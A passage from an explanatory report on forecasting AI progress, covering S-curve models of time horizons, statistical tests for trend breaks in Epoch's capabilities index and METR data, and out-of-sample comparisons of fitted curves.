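Here h is the time horizon, and R is again 1 for reasoning models and 0 for others. The curves B and S each rise from near 0 to near 1. The trend has six parameters, with two for the shape of each curve and γ₁ and γ₂ for their sizes. Ge and colleagues multiply the base and reasoning parts because reasoning depends on a strong base model. On a logarithmic scale, the product becomes a sum with one term for each technology.

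The forecast combines two S-curves, a base curve and a reasoning curve, fitted to data on 15 frontier models from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Each curve has an inflection point, where it begins to flatten. In the fit, this point falls on 21 November 2024 for the base curve and 6 June 2026 for the reasoning curve. The combined forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off.

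The forecast levels off because the model contains no third technology. Ge and colleagues argue that anyone who extends the exponential is in effect predicting that new breakthroughs will keep arriving. They accept that this could be reasonable, since breakthroughs have been common in the past decade, but say that more are not guaranteed. A forecaster can make a straight-line forecast without identifying the next breakthrough, by assuming that the combined effect of new methods will stay about as large as before.

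Ge and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified version of their model, if several technologies follow identical S-curves at regular intervals, their product grows roughly exponentially at first and levels off after the last inflection point. Each technology adds to the growth rate until it matures. With three technologies, the slope on a logarithmic scale falls from 3 to 2, then to 1 and 0. Because growth in this version can only slow down, the version can't explain the acceleration that METR and Epoch measured in 2024. Growth in the fitted model can speed up because its reasoning component starts contributing only with the first reasoning models.

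The evidence for the plateau is weak. Ge and colleagues tested the model on the same 15 data points they used to fit it. Its average squared error was 204, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, but it has six trend parameters to METR's two, and they say the comparison is not rigorous for that reason. They also measured the errors in minutes, while METR fits its line to logarithms. In minutes, a small percentage error on a two-hour horizon outweighs a tenfold error on GPT-2's two-second horizon, so which curve has the lower error depends largely on the newest AI models. The inflection point for reasoning fell more than six months after the last AI model in the data. No AI model had yet shown reasoning gains levelling off, so the date came from the assumed shape of the curve. Ge and colleagues say they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to offer a rigorous forecast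 of their own.

In the same paper, Ge and colleagues fitted a simpler curve to all the models, a single S-curve with an inflection point at 6 June 2025, but later time horizons count clearly against it. An S-curve of this kind levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after that date and had a horizon of 214 minutes in METR's January 2026 estimates, so the ceiling could not have been much above seven hours. Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, reached at least 16 hours, more than twice the ceiling.

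The model with separate base and reasoning curves is harder to judge. Up to July 2026, its forecast was nearly the same as METR's seven-month trend, which implied less than 9 hours when Claude Mythos Preview came out in April. Both forecasts were too low at that point, but this doesn't show whether growth levelled off later. METR's tasks at the time couldn't reliably measure a plateau above 16 hours. Epoch's September estimate of 14 points a year doesn't settle the question either, because Epoch fitted it to records that end in June 2026, a month before the predicted plateau.

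## Finding when a trend changed

A forecaster who divides a record into periods has to decide where one ends and the next begins. The usual method is to try many dates, fit a trend with a break at each, and keep the date that leaves the smallest error. But some date will always fit best, even if the underlying trend never changed, so the forecaster must also judge whether adding the break improves the fit by more than chance would.

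### Searching for the date

Epoch AI found the April 2024 bend in the Epoch Capabilities Index with a search of this kind. It started with 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept the 17 that set a record. It then chose 5,000 candidate dates, more than three for each day searched. The search range excluded the earliest and latest tenth of the dates because Epoch AI assumed that no break happened near either end.

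For each candidate date, Epoch used least squares to fit two lines that meet on that date, and recorded the remaining squared error (the residual sum of squares). This error was smallest for 8 April 2024, with slopes of 8.3 points a year before the break and 15.5 after it.

Epoch published the scores, so it is possible to refit the bend at other dates and see how much worse they do.

| Break date | Residual sum of squares | Points a year before | Points a year after |
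|---|---|---|---|
| No break | 236.8 | 10.9 | 10.9 |
| 17 March 2023 | 215.4 | 7.6 | 12.4 |
| 1 September 2023 | 175.7 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 1 January 2024 | 150.9 | 7.7 | 14.9 |
| 8 April 2024 | 138.2 | 8.3 | 15.5 |
| 19 August 2024 | 153.6 | 9.0 | 16.6 |
| 12 September 2024 | 158.8 | 9.1 | 16.8 |

The error changes slowly around its minimum. Placing the break on 12 September 2024, the day OpenAI released o1-mini, makes the error only 15% larger than at the best date. The estimate of 8 April 2024 is therefore not precise to the day or month. The estimated rate after the break is less sensitive to the date chosen, and stays between 14.9 and 16.8 points a year for any break from January to September 2024.

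Epoch measured the uncertainty with a bootstrap, as Kwa and colleagues did for METR's doubling time, but resampled models instead of tasks. Each sample was as large as the original dataset, but some models appeared more than once and others not at all. Epoch then found the record-setting models in each sample and fitted a new bend to them.

| Estimate | Best fit | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Break date | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |
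| Points a year before | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Points a year after | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Speed-up | 1.85 times | 1.3 to 3.1 times |

The interval for the date extends much further back than forward because there is little data before 2024. Between GPT-3.5 in March 2022 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, only GPT-4 set a record. A sample that changes one or two early records can shift the estimated date by a year.

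The true uncertainty is probably even larger, because Epoch's bootstrap changes which models are in the sample but treats their scores as exact, and the early scores are imprecise. The 90% interval for Gopher, the oldest of the 17 models, runs from 82 to 110, and GPT-4's runs from 115 to 133.

The same search on METR's time horizons dated their 40% acceleration to October 2024, six months after the best date for the index.

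### Comparing a bend with a straight line

A straight line is a special case of a bent one, so adding a bend can never make the fit worse. To decide whether the better fit justifies the extra parameters, Epoch used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), as in its analysis of training compute, and the similar Akaike information criterion (AIC):

AIC = n·ln(RSS/n) + 2k

BIC = n·ln(RSS/n) + k·ln(n)

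Here n is the number of data points, RSS is the residual sum of squares and k is the number of parameters. Lower scores are better. The straight line has two parameters and the line with a bend has four, including the break date.

| | Straight line | One bend |
|---|---|---|
| n·ln(RSS/n) | 44.8 | 35.6 |
| AIC | 48.8 | 43.6 |
| BIC | 50.4 | 47.0 |

The model with a bend scores better on both AIC and BIC. A difference in AIC converts to an evidence ratio of e^(difference/2), which here is e^(5.2/2), or about 13.5. The same conversion for BIC gives an approximate Bayes factor, which measures how much better one model predicted the data than the other. The rounded scores give a Bayes factor of e^(3.4/2), or about 5.5, and Epoch reports 5.7.

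A Bayes factor of 5.7 multiplies the odds the forecaster gave the bend before looking at the data, so the probability that the bend is real depends on those earlier odds. For a forecaster who started at even odds, it rises to 85%. One who thought a straight line four times as likely as a bend would end up with odds of 5.7 to 4 in favour of the bend, or about 59%.

Forecasters who have fitted bends to METR's series disagree about whether BIC is the right tool. Its defenders like that it penalises extra parameters, since anyone can improve a fit by adding a bend to catch the last point. Critics call the size of the penalty arbitrary, because it builds in assumptions that nobody chose about how likely bends are. They would rather state their own prior odds, such as four to one, and update them with a properly calculated Bayes factor. This takes more work, but it lets other people see where they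 disagree.

The break date may also deserve a larger penalty than an ordinary parameter, because a search over thousands of dates has many chances to find a lucky fit. With 17 models, each parameter adds ln(17), or 2.8, to BIC. If the date counted as two parameters, the bend's BIC would be 49.8, only slightly below the straight line's 50.4. If it counted as three, the straight line would have the lower BIC. AIC also penalizes extra parameters too lightly in small samples, and the standard correction cuts the evidence ratio from 13.5 to about 4.

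Epoch tested how much the result depended on particular models by drawing 2,000 random samples from the 17 record-setters. The trend with a bend had the better AIC in 90% of the samples and the better BIC in about 80%. This makes it unlikely that one or two models produced the result. But the samples all came from a series that already looked bent, so they can't show how often a steady trend with some noise would look bent by chance.

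### The Chow test and the cost of searching

The Chow test, which the economist Gregory Chow published in 1960, addresses that question when the forecaster knows the possible break date in advance. The forecaster fits one trend to the whole series, then fits a trend with a break at that date, and compares the errors:

F = [(RSS₁ − RSS₂) / q] / [RSS₂ / (n − p)]

RSS₁ is the error without a break, and RSS₂ is the error with one. q is the number of parameters that may change at the break, and p is the total number in the model with the break, excluding the break date. A large F means that adding the break reduced the error more than it usually would by chance.

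For Epoch's bend, only the slope may change, so q is 1 and p is 3. F is then (236.8 − 138.2) / (138.2/14) = 10.0. If Epoch had chosen 8 April 2024 before seeing any scores, the usual 5% threshold of 4.6 would apply, and a steady trend would give an F this large less than 1% of the time.

Epoch found the date by searching, so that threshold doesn't apply. Hansen (1992), in a paper on unstable economic models, explains that a date picked from the data can suggest a change where none occurred. A steady but noisy series gives small F values at most dates and a few large ones by chance, and a search always picks the largest.

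Taking the date from a known event may not solve the problem. Hansen gives the example of the 1974 oil shock, which economists remember as a turning point because they saw output slow down afterwards, so they have already used the data to choose the date. The same objection applies to a Chow test at the release of o1-mini and o1-preview, which gives an F statistic of 6.9, above the usual threshold. Forecasters think of that release as a turning point partly because the models scored so well.

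A better approach, which Richard Quandt proposed in 1960, is to calculate F at every allowed date and take the largest value, now called the sup-F statistic. Nobody knew how large this value had to be to indicate a change until Donald Andrews and others worked out thresholds around 1990. *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 2003) gives corrected values. The table shows his 5% thresholds, which apply to F multiplied by the number of parameters that may change.

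| What may change | Date fixed in the middle | Search over the middle 70% of the data |
|---|---|---|
| One parameter, such as the slope | 3.79 | 8.68 |
| Two parameters, such as level and slope | 5.97 | 11.72 |

Searching for the date of a change, instead of fixing it in advance, roughly doubles the evidence a forecaster needs. The threshold also rises as the search covers more of the data. For a search over the middle 80%, as in Epoch's analysis, the threshold is 9.11 when one parameter is allowed to change. Epoch's bend only just passes, with a test statistic of 10.0.

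Even that comparison is rough, because Andrews derived his thresholds for large samples without a time trend, while Epoch's series has only 17 points and is mostly trend. The search must also exclude some dates. *Testing and Estimating Structural Breaks in Time Series and Panel Data in Stata* (2021) describes the usual rule, which keeps every candidate break a minimum distance from the ends of the series and from other breaks. A search that follows this rule can't detect a change in the newest few models.

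### Simulating a series with no break

Instead of using thresholds from another source, a forecaster can simulate many series that have no break and run the same search on each. The p-value is the share of simulated series whose sup-F is at least as large as that of the real series. It estimates how often noise alone would produce a result at least that strong.

In his lecture notes *Structural Breaks* (2012), Hansen tests quarterly US economic output from 1960 to 2011 for a break. The test statistic was 27, which was highly significant under Andrews' large-sample theory (p = 0.008) but not under a bootstrap (p = 0.106). Hansen warns that the standard test finds breaks far too often in small samples. His example has many times more observations than any series of frontier models. *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics* (2025) recommends always taking thresholds from a bootstrap,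 even when standard ones exist.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, applied this method to AI progress. Their benchmark measures how well a model designs machine-learning experiments and learns from the results. For each of eight research problems, the model describes experiments, and a separate AI system, the same one every time, writes and runs the code. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip.

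The benchmark produces two measures from the same attempts:

- The compute multiplier compares how much computing a model and the best human expert need to reach the same result. A model that needs half as much as the expert scores 2.
- The performance multiplier compares their final results, however much of the computing budget each one used.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested for a break at every frontier model release date with at least three models on either side. For each date, they fitted one line to the logarithm of the compute multiplier before it and another after it, then calculated F. The largest F, 26.5, was for 11 December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2. The compute multiplier doubled every 14 months before that date and every 3 months after it.

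To test whether noise could explain this, they fitted one straight line to the whole series and recorded how far each model fell from it. They then built 3,000 artificial series by adding randomly drawn distances back to the line, and repeated the full search on each. Fewer than 1 in 1,000 had a sup-F of 26.5 or more.

The performance multiplier gave a different result. Its largest F was 7.2, on the same date, but 12% of the artificial series reached an F at least that high (p = 0.12). Jaffe and Sherburn therefore kept a single trend, with a doubling time of 14.6 months.

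That second result also shows that the simpler tests can mislead. With 17 frontier models, an ordinary Chow test at the chosen date would give a p-value of about 0.008 for an F of 7.2. Andrews' table would also count it as a break, because twice F is 14.4, which is above the threshold of 11.72. Unlike these two tests, the simulation showed that noise produces values this large fairly often.

A p-value of 0.12 isn't evidence that the performance multiplier kept growing at a constant rate, because 17 models may be too few to detect a modest change. The two measures can also differ because they use different scales. From GPT-5.2 to Claude Opus 5.5, the best model in the study, the compute multiplier rose from 0.28 to 2.30 and the performance multiplier only from 0.70 to 1.14. If results improve slowly late in an attempt, a slightly better final result can correspond to a large reduction in compute.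 A forecaster who reports a break should name the measure it applies to.

The break in the compute multiplier still appeared under most of the changes Jaffe and Sherburn made to the analysis. They changed one choice at a time, such as which models to include, and repeated the analysis on random samples of tasks and attempts. At least 91% of samples still showed a break under every change but one. Leaving out the two newest models lowered the share to 82%.

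These simulations treat each model's distance from the trend as unrelated to the previous model's, but developers often build a model on its predecessor, so the successors of an unusually strong model may also be above the trend. Long runs above or below the line can then look like a change of slope. *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (Casini and Perron, 2018) reviews tests designed to work even when such deviations never fade. Neither Epoch nor Jaffe and Sherburn report using one.

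### When the series may have more than one break

Epoch fitted a trend line that can bend at the break but not jump, while the form of the Chow test that Jaffe and Sherburn used allows a jump. Fitting two separate lines to Epoch's 17 scores gives a different result.

| Model | Residual sum of squares | BIC | Points a year before | Points a year after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 236.8 | 50.4 | 10.9 | 10.9 |
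| One bend, April 2024 | 138.2 | 47.0 | 8.3 | 15.5 |
| Two separate lines | 87.0 | 41.9 | 14.6 | 16.0 |

The model with two separate lines fits best when the split falls between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. It fits better than the bend, even after the penalty for its extra parameter. But the estimated speed-up falls from 85% to about 10%, and the second line instead starts about 14 points below where the first would have been.

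The record can't fall, so the drop represents a pause. The drop equals about a year of progress at the earlier rate, and almost exactly a year passed between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. On this reading, the frontier moved quickly until GPT-4, barely moved for a year, and then moved quickly again. A model with one bend has to average the fast start and the pause into a single slow period.

This doesn't refute Epoch's finding of an acceleration, because the first line depends on GPT-4 and four models released within about three months of each other, which gives its slope a standard error of about 4 points a year. Those models' scores are also the least certain in the series. Epoch says that dropping the data from before 2023 doesn't substantially change its conclusions, but doing so leaves little except the pause in the earlier period, so almost any later rate would look like an acceleration.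 There is a strong case that progress after early 2024 was faster than in 2023, but a much weaker one that it was faster than in 2022.

Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron developed the standard method for finding several breaks. For a given number of breaks, it finds the dates that give the smallest total error. Trying every combination of dates would be impractical in a long series, so a computer calculates the error once for each possible stretch of consecutive data points, then finds the combination of stretches with the smallest total. A series of 17 points has at most 153 such stretches.

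The forecaster must also choose the number of breaks. One approach is to start with none and keep testing whether one more would help, but Casini and Perron warn that this can stop too early. If the first and third periods are alike, as when fast progress pauses and then resumes at a similar pace, a test for a single break may find nothing because the two halves of the series don't look very different.

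Casini and Perron recommend starting with a "double maximum" test, which compares no breaks with any number up to a limit, usually five. If it detects a break, the forecaster can then test how many there are. *Bootstrapping Structural Change Tests* (2018) provides bootstrap versions of the sup-F test and the test for one more break.

Casini and Perron note that estimating breaks one at a time is also unreliable for a linear trend, and forecasters fit linear trends to both the Epoch index and METR's horizons. In many other models, a search for one break will find the larger of two, and the forecaster can then look for the other on either side of it. With a linear trend, forecasters would have to search for all the breaks together, and 17 points are very few for estimating even a three-period model.

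### How far to trust the date

In METR's series, the estimated date of a bend depends on which models are included. Forecasters refitted the bend thousands of times, leaving out a random fifth of the frontier models each time. The middle 90% of the estimated dates ran from the start of 2023 to mid-May 2024, and half fell between late February and early May 2024. Epoch's interval for its own index has a similar long tail of early dates.

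Epoch's date for METR's series, October 2024, falls outside that range. A random fifth is too small a change to show the effect of choosing different models or using a different version of the horizon estimates. In the copy of METR's data that Epoch published, a bend in October fits best, but one in early March reduces the error about 70% as much. The fit also depends on Claude Opus 4.5, the newest model and the one furthest above the straight line. Epoch lists its horizon as 289 minutes, with an interval from 109 to 1,225 minutes.

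A bend in a trend is harder to date when the slopes before and after it are similar, because moving the bend by a few months then barely changes the fitted line. Casini and Perron note more generally that larger changes are easier to date. Epoch estimates a much smaller speed-up in METR's series than in its own index, so the break in METR's series should be harder to date.

The interval can also depend heavily on how it is calculated. Hansen's best estimate for the possible break in US output growth was the last quarter of 1980. One standard method gave a 90% interval from 1979 to 1982. Another, designed for small changes, gave 1981 to 2011, which leaves out the best estimate and includes almost every date after it. Hansen recommends calculating both.

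TasteVal's break is easier to date because the doubling time fell sharply. Jaffe and Sherburn let the date vary in 1,000 random samples, and it stayed at the release of GPT-5.2 in 48% of them. It moved to the release of GPT-5.4 in another 20%, and to other nearby releases in most of the rest.

Letting the date vary also captures more of the uncertainty in the new rate. The 95% interval for the later doubling time was 2.3 to 4.8 months with the break fixed in December 2025, and widened to 1.7 to 5.0 months when the date could vary between samples.

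The exact date of a break may not matter much for a forecast. Hansen describes research showing that the best window of data to fit usually includes some from before the break. The older data biases the estimated rate a little, but the extra points make it less noisy. In simulations, complicated rules for choosing how much older data to keep did little better than starting at the estimated break. On Epoch's index, moving the bend from January to September 2024 changes the later rate by about 2 points a year, or roughly 4 points over a two-year forecast.

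## Testing which model predicts later results

A close fit to past scores is weak evidence about future ones, because a flexible curve can match past patterns that won't continue. For example, suppose a forecaster had used the index scores that Epoch AI published in September 2026 to fit both a straight line and a quadratic curve, y = a + bt + ct², to the 11 record-setting models from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-5 in August 2025.

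| Curve | Residual sum of squares | BIC | Forecast for 9 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 145 | 33.2 | 158.5 |
| Quadratic | 41 | 21.6 | 177.4 |

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and it scored 162.5. The quadratic fits the earlier scores far better than the straight line does, even after BIC's penalty for its extra parameter. But the quadratic's forecast is 15 points too high, while the straight line's is 4 points too low. The quadratic fits the pause after GPT-4 and the quick rise that followed as an acceleration that continues indefinitely.

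An out-of-sample test can expose such a failure. The forecaster fits each curve to the earlier results only, then measures how far its predictions are from the later ones. Holding out random results from the middle of the series would be too easy a test, because the curve would only have to interpolate between known scores.

### Epoch's comparison of eight curves

Epoch AI ran out-of-sample tests on four measures of capability in its April 2026 report, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*:

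- the ECI, with an added score for GPT-3.5 that takes the series back to March 2022
- the natural logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- a mathematics index that combines question-by-question results from several sets of problems, including FrontierMath and mock papers for the AIME, an American school competition
- an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write code to solve unusual machine-learning problems.

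Epoch built the last two indices with the same kind of item response model that underlies the ECI. On WeirdML, a model can score above 0% by guessing, and some problems have a ceiling below 100%, so Epoch rescaled the accuracy on each problem to run from 0 at the guessing rate to 1 at the ceiling.

To check that the choice of models didn't drive the result, Epoch prepared each dataset in four ways. The default kept only models that set a record on release. Another kept the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind whether or not they set a record, which avoids favouring models with lucky scores. The other two turned the records into daily series. One carried the best score forward until a new model beat it, and the other drew a straight line from each record to the next, which stops a burst of releases from looking like faster progress.

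Epoch fitted eight curves to every version of the data. The table lists them from the slowest implied growth to the fastest, where t is the number of years since the first observation.

| Curve | Equation | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | y = a + bt | A constant rate |
| Two separate lines | y = a + bt, fitted separately to reasoning and non-reasoning models | A jump, a new rate or both with reasoning models |
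| Line with an optional break | One line, or a line with one break if BIC favours it | At most one change, at a date found from the data |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c·ln t) | A rate that rises more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | A rate that rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | A rate that rises as a power of time |
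| Exponential | y = a + b·e^(ct) | A rate that rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | A score that becomes infinite at time t₀ |

On METR's measure, y is already a logarithm, so the exponential curve means that the horizon's doubling time itself keeps shrinking.

For the ECI, Epoch first fitted all eight curves to scores up to June 2024 and compared their predictions with all later scores. It then added the next observation and repeated the process until the data ran out. The first cutoff was January 2024 for METR's horizons, September 2024 for the mathematics index and January 2025 for WeirdML. Epoch chose these cutoffs to give each curve at least four or five points to fit.

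The first fits therefore rest on very little data. GPT-3.5 is the earliest point in the ECI series, and its 90% interval in an older Epoch AI table is 104 to 122, which is wide enough to change the early slope considerably.

Epoch scored each curve by its root mean square error:

error = √(average of (actual score − predicted score)²)

Squaring makes large misses count for more, so one miss of 4 points adds as much to the total as sixteen misses of 1 point. Epoch calculated the error for the next observation alone and for all observations within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months of the cutoff. It decided in advance to use the six-month error as its main measure, as a compromise between testing a real forecast and having enough later data.

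Small differences in average error could easily be luck, so Epoch also checked how stable the ranking was. It dropped one model at a time, or a tenth of the days at a time in the daily series, and recalculated the errors. A curve counted as one of the best if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these reruns. In a series of 20 models or fewer, a curve needs to beat the winner in only one rerun to qualify. Epoch describes this method as approximate rather than a formal statistical test.

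### Which curves predicted best

Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best across the ECI, METR's horizons and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started higher and improved roughly two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. Epoch AI reached the same broad conclusions with all four ways of preparing the data.

Several accelerating curves also predicted well on each of these three measures, which is why Epoch says it can't determine a precise growth rate. The results are strong evidence against one constant rate since 2023. They are much weaker evidence about whether the rate changed once and then settled, as the two lines imply, or is still rising, and these two possibilities lead to very different forecasts.

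A single straight line predicted best on WeirdML V2. Epoch offers two possible explanations. One is that WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers haven't focused their reinforcement learning on working under such tight limits. The other is that the WeirdML data cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so the test might miss a real change.

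The first explanation would mean that progress sped up only on the kinds of work that developers trained for, whereas under the second the WeirdML result is weak evidence either way. The timing of the test makes the second explanation more plausible. The first forecasts start in January 2025, four months after o1-mini, so the test never checked whether a curve fitted before reasoning models arrived could predict WeirdML scores afterward.

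Even without WeirdML, the evidence covers a narrow range of abilities. The three measures on which progress sped up draw mostly on programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning because their answers can be checked. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks without such answers.

### A small test: from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5

Anyone can run a simple version of this test with two straight lines that both end at GPT-5. One starts at GPT-4, as a single trend would, and the other at o1-mini. Scores from the September table of Epoch AI give the slopes:

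from GPT-4: (150.00 − 126.19) / 877 days = 0.0271 points a day, or 9.9 a year

from o1-mini: (150.00 − 136.64) / 329 days = 0.0406 points a day, or 14.8 a year

Claude Fable 5 came out 306 days after GPT-5. The single trend from GPT-4 predicts a score of 150.00 + 0.0271 × 306, or about 158.3, and the line from o1-mini predicts about 162.4. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.48, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8, so the single trend's prediction falls just below the interval.

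The steeper line's near-perfect prediction was partly luck, because a line through only two points depends heavily on both. Starting it at o1, which OpenAI released three months after o1-mini, gives 159.6. Starting it at Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released three months before o1-mini, gives 164.8.

A least-squares fit is less sensitive to individual models. The next table compares a line fitted to all 11 records up to GPT-5 with a line fitted to the six reasoning models among them.

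| Model | Release | Score | Line through all 11 records | Line through 6 reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150.3 | 150.2 | 152.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.6 | 154.2 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 152.4 | 155.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 156.2 | 154.3 | 157.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 155.3 | 158.4 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 156.9 | 160.2 |
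| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 158.5 | 162.0 |

Over all seven models, the root mean square error is 3.0 points for the single line and 1.2 for the reasoning line. But the single line was almost exactly right about GPT-5 Pro, the first new record, while the reasoning line was more than 2 points too high. A forecaster who compared the two lines in October 2025 would have picked the single line, which was less accurate overall.

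### What hindsight adds to the example

The example divides the record at o1-mini because forecasters now know that reasoning models became the most capable. In June 2024, when Epoch's test on the ECI begins, nobody could have fitted a separate line to reasoning models, because developers hadn't released any. Withholding the later scores from the fit doesn't remove the advantage of hindsight, since forecasters got the idea for the split from those scores.

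A forecast made in June 2024 would have been much too low with either approach. A straight line through the five records from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet puts the frontier at about 130 in mid-December 2024, or 131 if GPT-3.5 is included. The full version of o1, which OpenAI released at that time, scored 142.7. A period model would have given the same forecast as the single trend because it had no second period to fit yet. The test supports using a period model after a change has become visible, but doesn't show that anyone can predict the change.

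Later models also affect the old scores, because Epoch estimates all the scores jointly. In Epoch AI's earlier table, which ends in December 2025, GPT-4 has 125.8 points instead of 126.2, and o1-mini has 136.4 instead of 136.6. With those earlier scores, the two-point lines predict 158.4 and 162.6 for Claude Fable 5, so the revisions barely change the predictions.

Other revisions are larger. Between the two tables, Gemini 3 Pro fell from 154.0 to 153.1 and GPT-5.2 rose from 152.0 to 153.3, which reversed their order. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a new way of calculating the index that Epoch has adopted, so old scores may change again. The revisions don't favour any particular curve, because the calculation ignores release dates.

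In a stricter test, Epoch fitted its reasoning line to data downloaded on 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The line gave a score of 165.3 for 3 September, with a 90% prediction interval from 162.0 to 170.8. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 166.

This result supports the reasoning line but is only weak evidence against a single trend that is kept up to date. A least-squares line through all 18 records available on 1 September gives 164.3, only a point lower. The best argument for the simpler method is that each new record moves the single line towards the current rate, so a forecaster who keeps refitting it will catch up without having to identify a break, though the forecasts will be too low in the meantime. Without refitting, the line drawn from GPT-4 to GPT-5 in the earlier example gives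 only 160.6 for GPT-6 Astra.

### Six-month errors and five-year forecasts

Quite different growth rates are hard to tell apart over six months. The slopes of the two-point lines through GPT-5 differ by 4.9 points a year, so the lines are only about 2.5 points apart after six months, while the 90% prediction interval around Epoch AI's reasoning line was 8 points wide in June 2026. GPT-5.3 Codex came out almost exactly six months after GPT-5, and one line predicted a score 1.3 points too low and the other 1.2 points too high.

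After five years, the same two lines would be 25 points apart, or about five doublings of METR's horizon by Epoch's rough conversion. Accelerating curves can diverge from a straight line even faster. If forecasters choose between models based on a difference of a few tenths of a point in average six-month error, that difference may be noise, but their choice can greatly change a five-year forecast.

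Longer tests would separate the curves more clearly, but few are possible. Epoch tested forecasts at most 12 months ahead. No forecast made since GPT-4's release can have a five-year test yet, because GPT-4 came out less than four years before the end of 2026. METR's series goes back to 2019, but a five-year test would have to fit its line to the few models released by 2021.

A five-year forecast also has to allow for changes in the rate of progress that haven't happened yet. A curve does well on six-month tests mostly by tracking the current rate, so these tests favour models that adapt quickly. Accuracy over five years may depend largely on how often the rate changes, which a comparison built around one change can't measure.

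Predicting ECI scores well also doesn't guarantee a good forecast of what AI systems can do at work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch tried six AI models on its own staff's tasks and none met its standard for an employee, including the two at the top of the ECI. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares extrapolations of METR's chart with OpenAI's data on real research work. The length of task that OpenAI's systems could handle at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. Real research work is messier than METR's tasks, so a curve could predict benchmark horizons well and still predict performance on real work poorly.

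### How few independent tests there are

Epoch's procedure averages many forecast errors, but these come from heavily overlapping data. Each training window adds one observation to the previous window, and the same later models serve repeatedly as test data. Only three non-overlapping six-month periods fit between June 2024 and the report's publication in April 2026. The three measures that sped up also share many models, including GPT-5. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than three independent results would be, because one unusually strong release can raise all three.

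All three also test the same historical change. Ideally, a forecaster would have dozens of past breaks to count how often the newest period's trend predicted better than the whole record. The history of training compute includes one case where the newest period's trend predicted worse, because the slower trend of the Large-Scale Era gave a forecast for 2023 that was far too low.

The change in the ECI may come mainly from one company. In November 2026, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* compared each developer's best models separately. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did not increase until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. OpenAI held most of the records after its speed-up, so its trend was nearly the same as the frontier trend.

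Anthropic's later speed-up could be a second test of period models, but nostalgebraist suspects that it came from the same large-scale training of reasoning models, adopted later. If so, the two companies' speed-ups had the same cause, and neither helps much in predicting what a different cause would do.

The latest period's trend may already be out of date. METR investigated Anthropic's progress in November 2026, and thezvi summarises the findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones). METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. The evidence for this acceleration comes partly from models that Anthropic hadn't released, so a line fitted only to public models could keep predicting their record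 results well without reflecting the acceleration.

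## Deciding whether a break reflects new methods or new measurements

A trend can predict later scores well and still mislead if its break came from the measurements rather than the models. If developers found a better way to train models, the faster rate should last as long as that method keeps producing gains. But if the tasks or the scale changed, scores may have risen faster without any speedup in capability.

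### Reasoning models and the timing problem

The leading explanation for the 2024 break is that developers began to use much more reinforcement learning, which led to the first reasoning models. However, the best-fitting break date for the ECI, 8 April 2024, is five months before OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, and the 90% interval ends more than three weeks before that release.

Non-reasoning models also sped up. The table compares some of their record scores with the straight line that Epoch AI fitted to all ten.

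| Non-reasoning model | Release | Score | Fitted line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 123.0 | +3.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | 129.2 | −2.7 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 130.5 | −1.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | September 2024 | 132.7 | 132.8 | −0.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, new version | October 2024 | 134.3 | 133.3 | +1.0 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 | 135.6 | +2.1 |

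The scores start above the line, fall below it and end above it again, as happens when a straight line runs through a series that bends upwards. The record was nearly flat for a year after GPT-4, and the faster pace then began before anyone could use a reasoning model. The record rose 3.5 points in the 16 weeks from Claude 3 Opus to the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, or about 11 points a year.

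### Three replies to the timing problem

One reply is that the April date is probably too early, because Epoch AI's model allowed the trend's slope to change but not its level to jump. Reasoning models brought both changes, and a continuous line can only approximate a jump by starting to rise more steeply before it happens.

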